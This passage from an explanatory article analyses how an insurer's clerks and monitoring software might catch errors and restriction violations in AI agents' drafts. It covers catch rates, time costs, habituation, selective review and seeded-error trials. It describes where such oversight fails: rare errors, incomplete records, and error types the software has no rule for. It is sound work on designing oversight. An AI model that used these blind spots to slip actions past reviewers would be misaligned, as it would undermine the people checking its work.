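The full log adds 22.3 seconds per draft and raises the catch rate by 0.225. When half the items are wrong, as in the experiment, catching one more error takes a little over three minutes. When 1% are wrong it takes 2.75 hours, and when one in 1,000 is wrong it takes more than 27 hours. The 2.75 hours is far less than the rough estimate of 124 hours for a hospital double check. The insurer might be willing to pay for 2.75 hours of a clerk's time to stop a wrongful denial of a large claim, but would be less willing to do so for a £10 mistake.

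The full log can also take up colleagues' time, because it leads to about 18 more refusals of good drafts for each extra error caught. If a colleague needs five minutes to sort out each of these, the total time per extra catch rises from 2.75 to about 4.3 hours. With either screen, only about one in 19 refused drafts is wrong, so a supervisor who handles the refusals may well tell the clerk to be less fussy.

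Both screens would probably perform worse in practice than these figures suggest. The volunteers knew they were in a study of approvals, nobody timed them against a target, and they had no time to get bored. Half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to suspect the next one. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend repeating the study with different violation rates.

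In Wolfe's visual search experiment, the catch rate fell from 93% to 70%. If people's sensitivity stayed the same, their criterion must have risen by $z(0.93) - z(0.70)$, or about 0.95. If the clerk's criterion rose by the same amount, the clerk would catch 1.4 of the ten errors with the ordinary prompt and 3.1 with the full log. The clerk would also refuse fewer good drafts, about ten with the prompt and 18 with the log. Each extra catch would take about 3.7 hours. The 0.95 comes from a very different task, so these figures illustrate the direction of the change and not its size.

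The calculation also assumes that the clerk keeps reading the log. A clerk who stops would work faster but lose the extra catches. The times may also be too low because they are based on medians, and a few drafts that take many minutes would add a lot to the total.

### Tracing fewer drafts

Suppose the insurer can't spare 10.7 hours and gives the clerk the 4.5 hours that the ordinary prompt takes. At 38.6 seconds each, the clerk can trace 422 drafts with the full log. If the other 578 go through unreviewed, the clerk catches $6.75s$ errors, where $s$ is the share of all errors that are in the 422 traced drafts. That is more than the ordinary prompt's 4.5 only if $s$ is greater than two thirds.

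Picking drafts at random would not achieve this. A random 422 would contain about 42% of the errors, and the clerk would catch fewer than three. At these rates, the clerk would catch more by looking quickly at every draft. But if the low-prevalence effect cut the catch rates as in the illustration above, the 422 drafts would need to contain only about 45% of the errors. Selective review can more easily do better when people catch fewer errors at a glance.

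Selective review therefore depends on how well the insurer can predict which drafts are wrong. Hossain and colleagues also built software that compares an agent's recorded steps with the user's restriction. In a test without human reviewers, the software raised an alert or reported missing evidence for 113 of 120 violations and seven of 120 legitimate actions. Software that accurate would flag about 67 of the insurer's 1,000 drafts, including nine of the ten errors. The clerk could trace those 67 in about 43 minutes, catching 6.4 errors and refusing about seven good drafts. The clerk would also have more reason to stay alert, since about one in seven flagged drafts would be wrong.

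The insurer probably won't do as well. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves, and the software had a clear rule and a nearly complete record. When they removed part of the record, the software detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. The insurer's software could compare a lapse date with a policy schedule in the same way, but it might have no rule for deciding whether a burst pipe counts as a flood. If it can't detect an error in a draft, the clerk won't see that draft.

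Letting the other 933 drafts pass unseen might also break the law, since Britain's draft guidance on automated decisions calls for human involvement in every decision about a person. The clerk could instead use the ordinary prompt for those drafts. At the same rates, the whole queue would take about five hours and the clerk would catch 6.6 errors, nearly as many as by tracing all 1,000 drafts. Tracing a small random sample of the unflagged drafts would help the insurer learn what its software misses.

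Another way to shorten the queue is to ask for approval less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects. It interrupts the user during the work only for sensitive files, such as those containing passwords. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary permission prompts, and users had fewer decisions to make. This works for changes that the software can undo, but it would not help with a payment that has already left the insurer's account.

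### How to test a real queue

The insurer could test whether forced review works for its own clerks by planting errors. Airports already test screeners in a similar way with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose results fall below a set standard in a month have to retrain. The insurer could, for example, plant a draft with a wrong lapse date, which its software would intercept before it reached a customer.

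Seeded errors can also help reviewers catch more of the real ones. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of these when the researchers added 50 extra displays and gave the answer after each one. For about half of the students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered among the others. For the rest, they came in a single block and only half contained a T. The two methods worked about equally well, and false alarms did not increase. In a later version with eye tracking, the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Wolfe's group had earlier tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In those experiments, false alarms also rose.

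The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of error. When Becker and colleagues had people search for a T or an O but planted only one of the two, people got no better at finding the other. An insurer that planted only wrong dates would teach its clerks to look for wrong dates. Its measured catch rate would be high, but the clerks would still miss letters that reinstate a policy. To choose realistic errors to plant, the insurer should first have experts re-examine a sample of approved drafts and see which kinds occur.

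To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 45% to 67.5%, a test would need about 72 seeded errors in each group of clerks. Detecting an increase from 45% to 55% would take nearly 400 per group. These are minimum numbers, because several decisions by the same clerk provide less information than decisions by different clerks. Seeding ten errors in every 1,000 drafts would double the prevalence of errors to 2%, and each group would still have to review 7,200 drafts to encounter 72 seeded errors.

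The insurer should then assign clerks at random to either the ordinary approve button or the forced review, with the same seeds and mix of claims. Assigning individual drafts at random would be less useful, because a clerk who has to open the schedule for half of the drafts may start opening it for the others. If the insurer plans to allow more time for the forced review, it needs a group that gets the extra time without the requirement. Otherwise, it can't tell whether clerks caught more errors because the software made them open the schedule or because they were less rushed.

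Seeds measure only the error-catch rate. To measure the false-refusal rate, someone should judge a random sample of both refused and approved drafts without knowing the clerk's group or decision. The software can record how long each decision took and which documents the clerk opened.

The test should run for at least six months, with separate results for each month. An overall average could hide a strong start followed by a steady decline, which is what habituation would look like. The logs would help explain a decline. If clerks still open the schedule in the sixth month but catch fewer seeded errors, they have probably stopped reading it. If they catch fewer errors only in weeks when the queue is longest, the insurer has a staffing problem that a different screen won't fix.

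The insurer would have to keep planting errors after the trial. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common, so the catch rate could fall again once the planting stopped.
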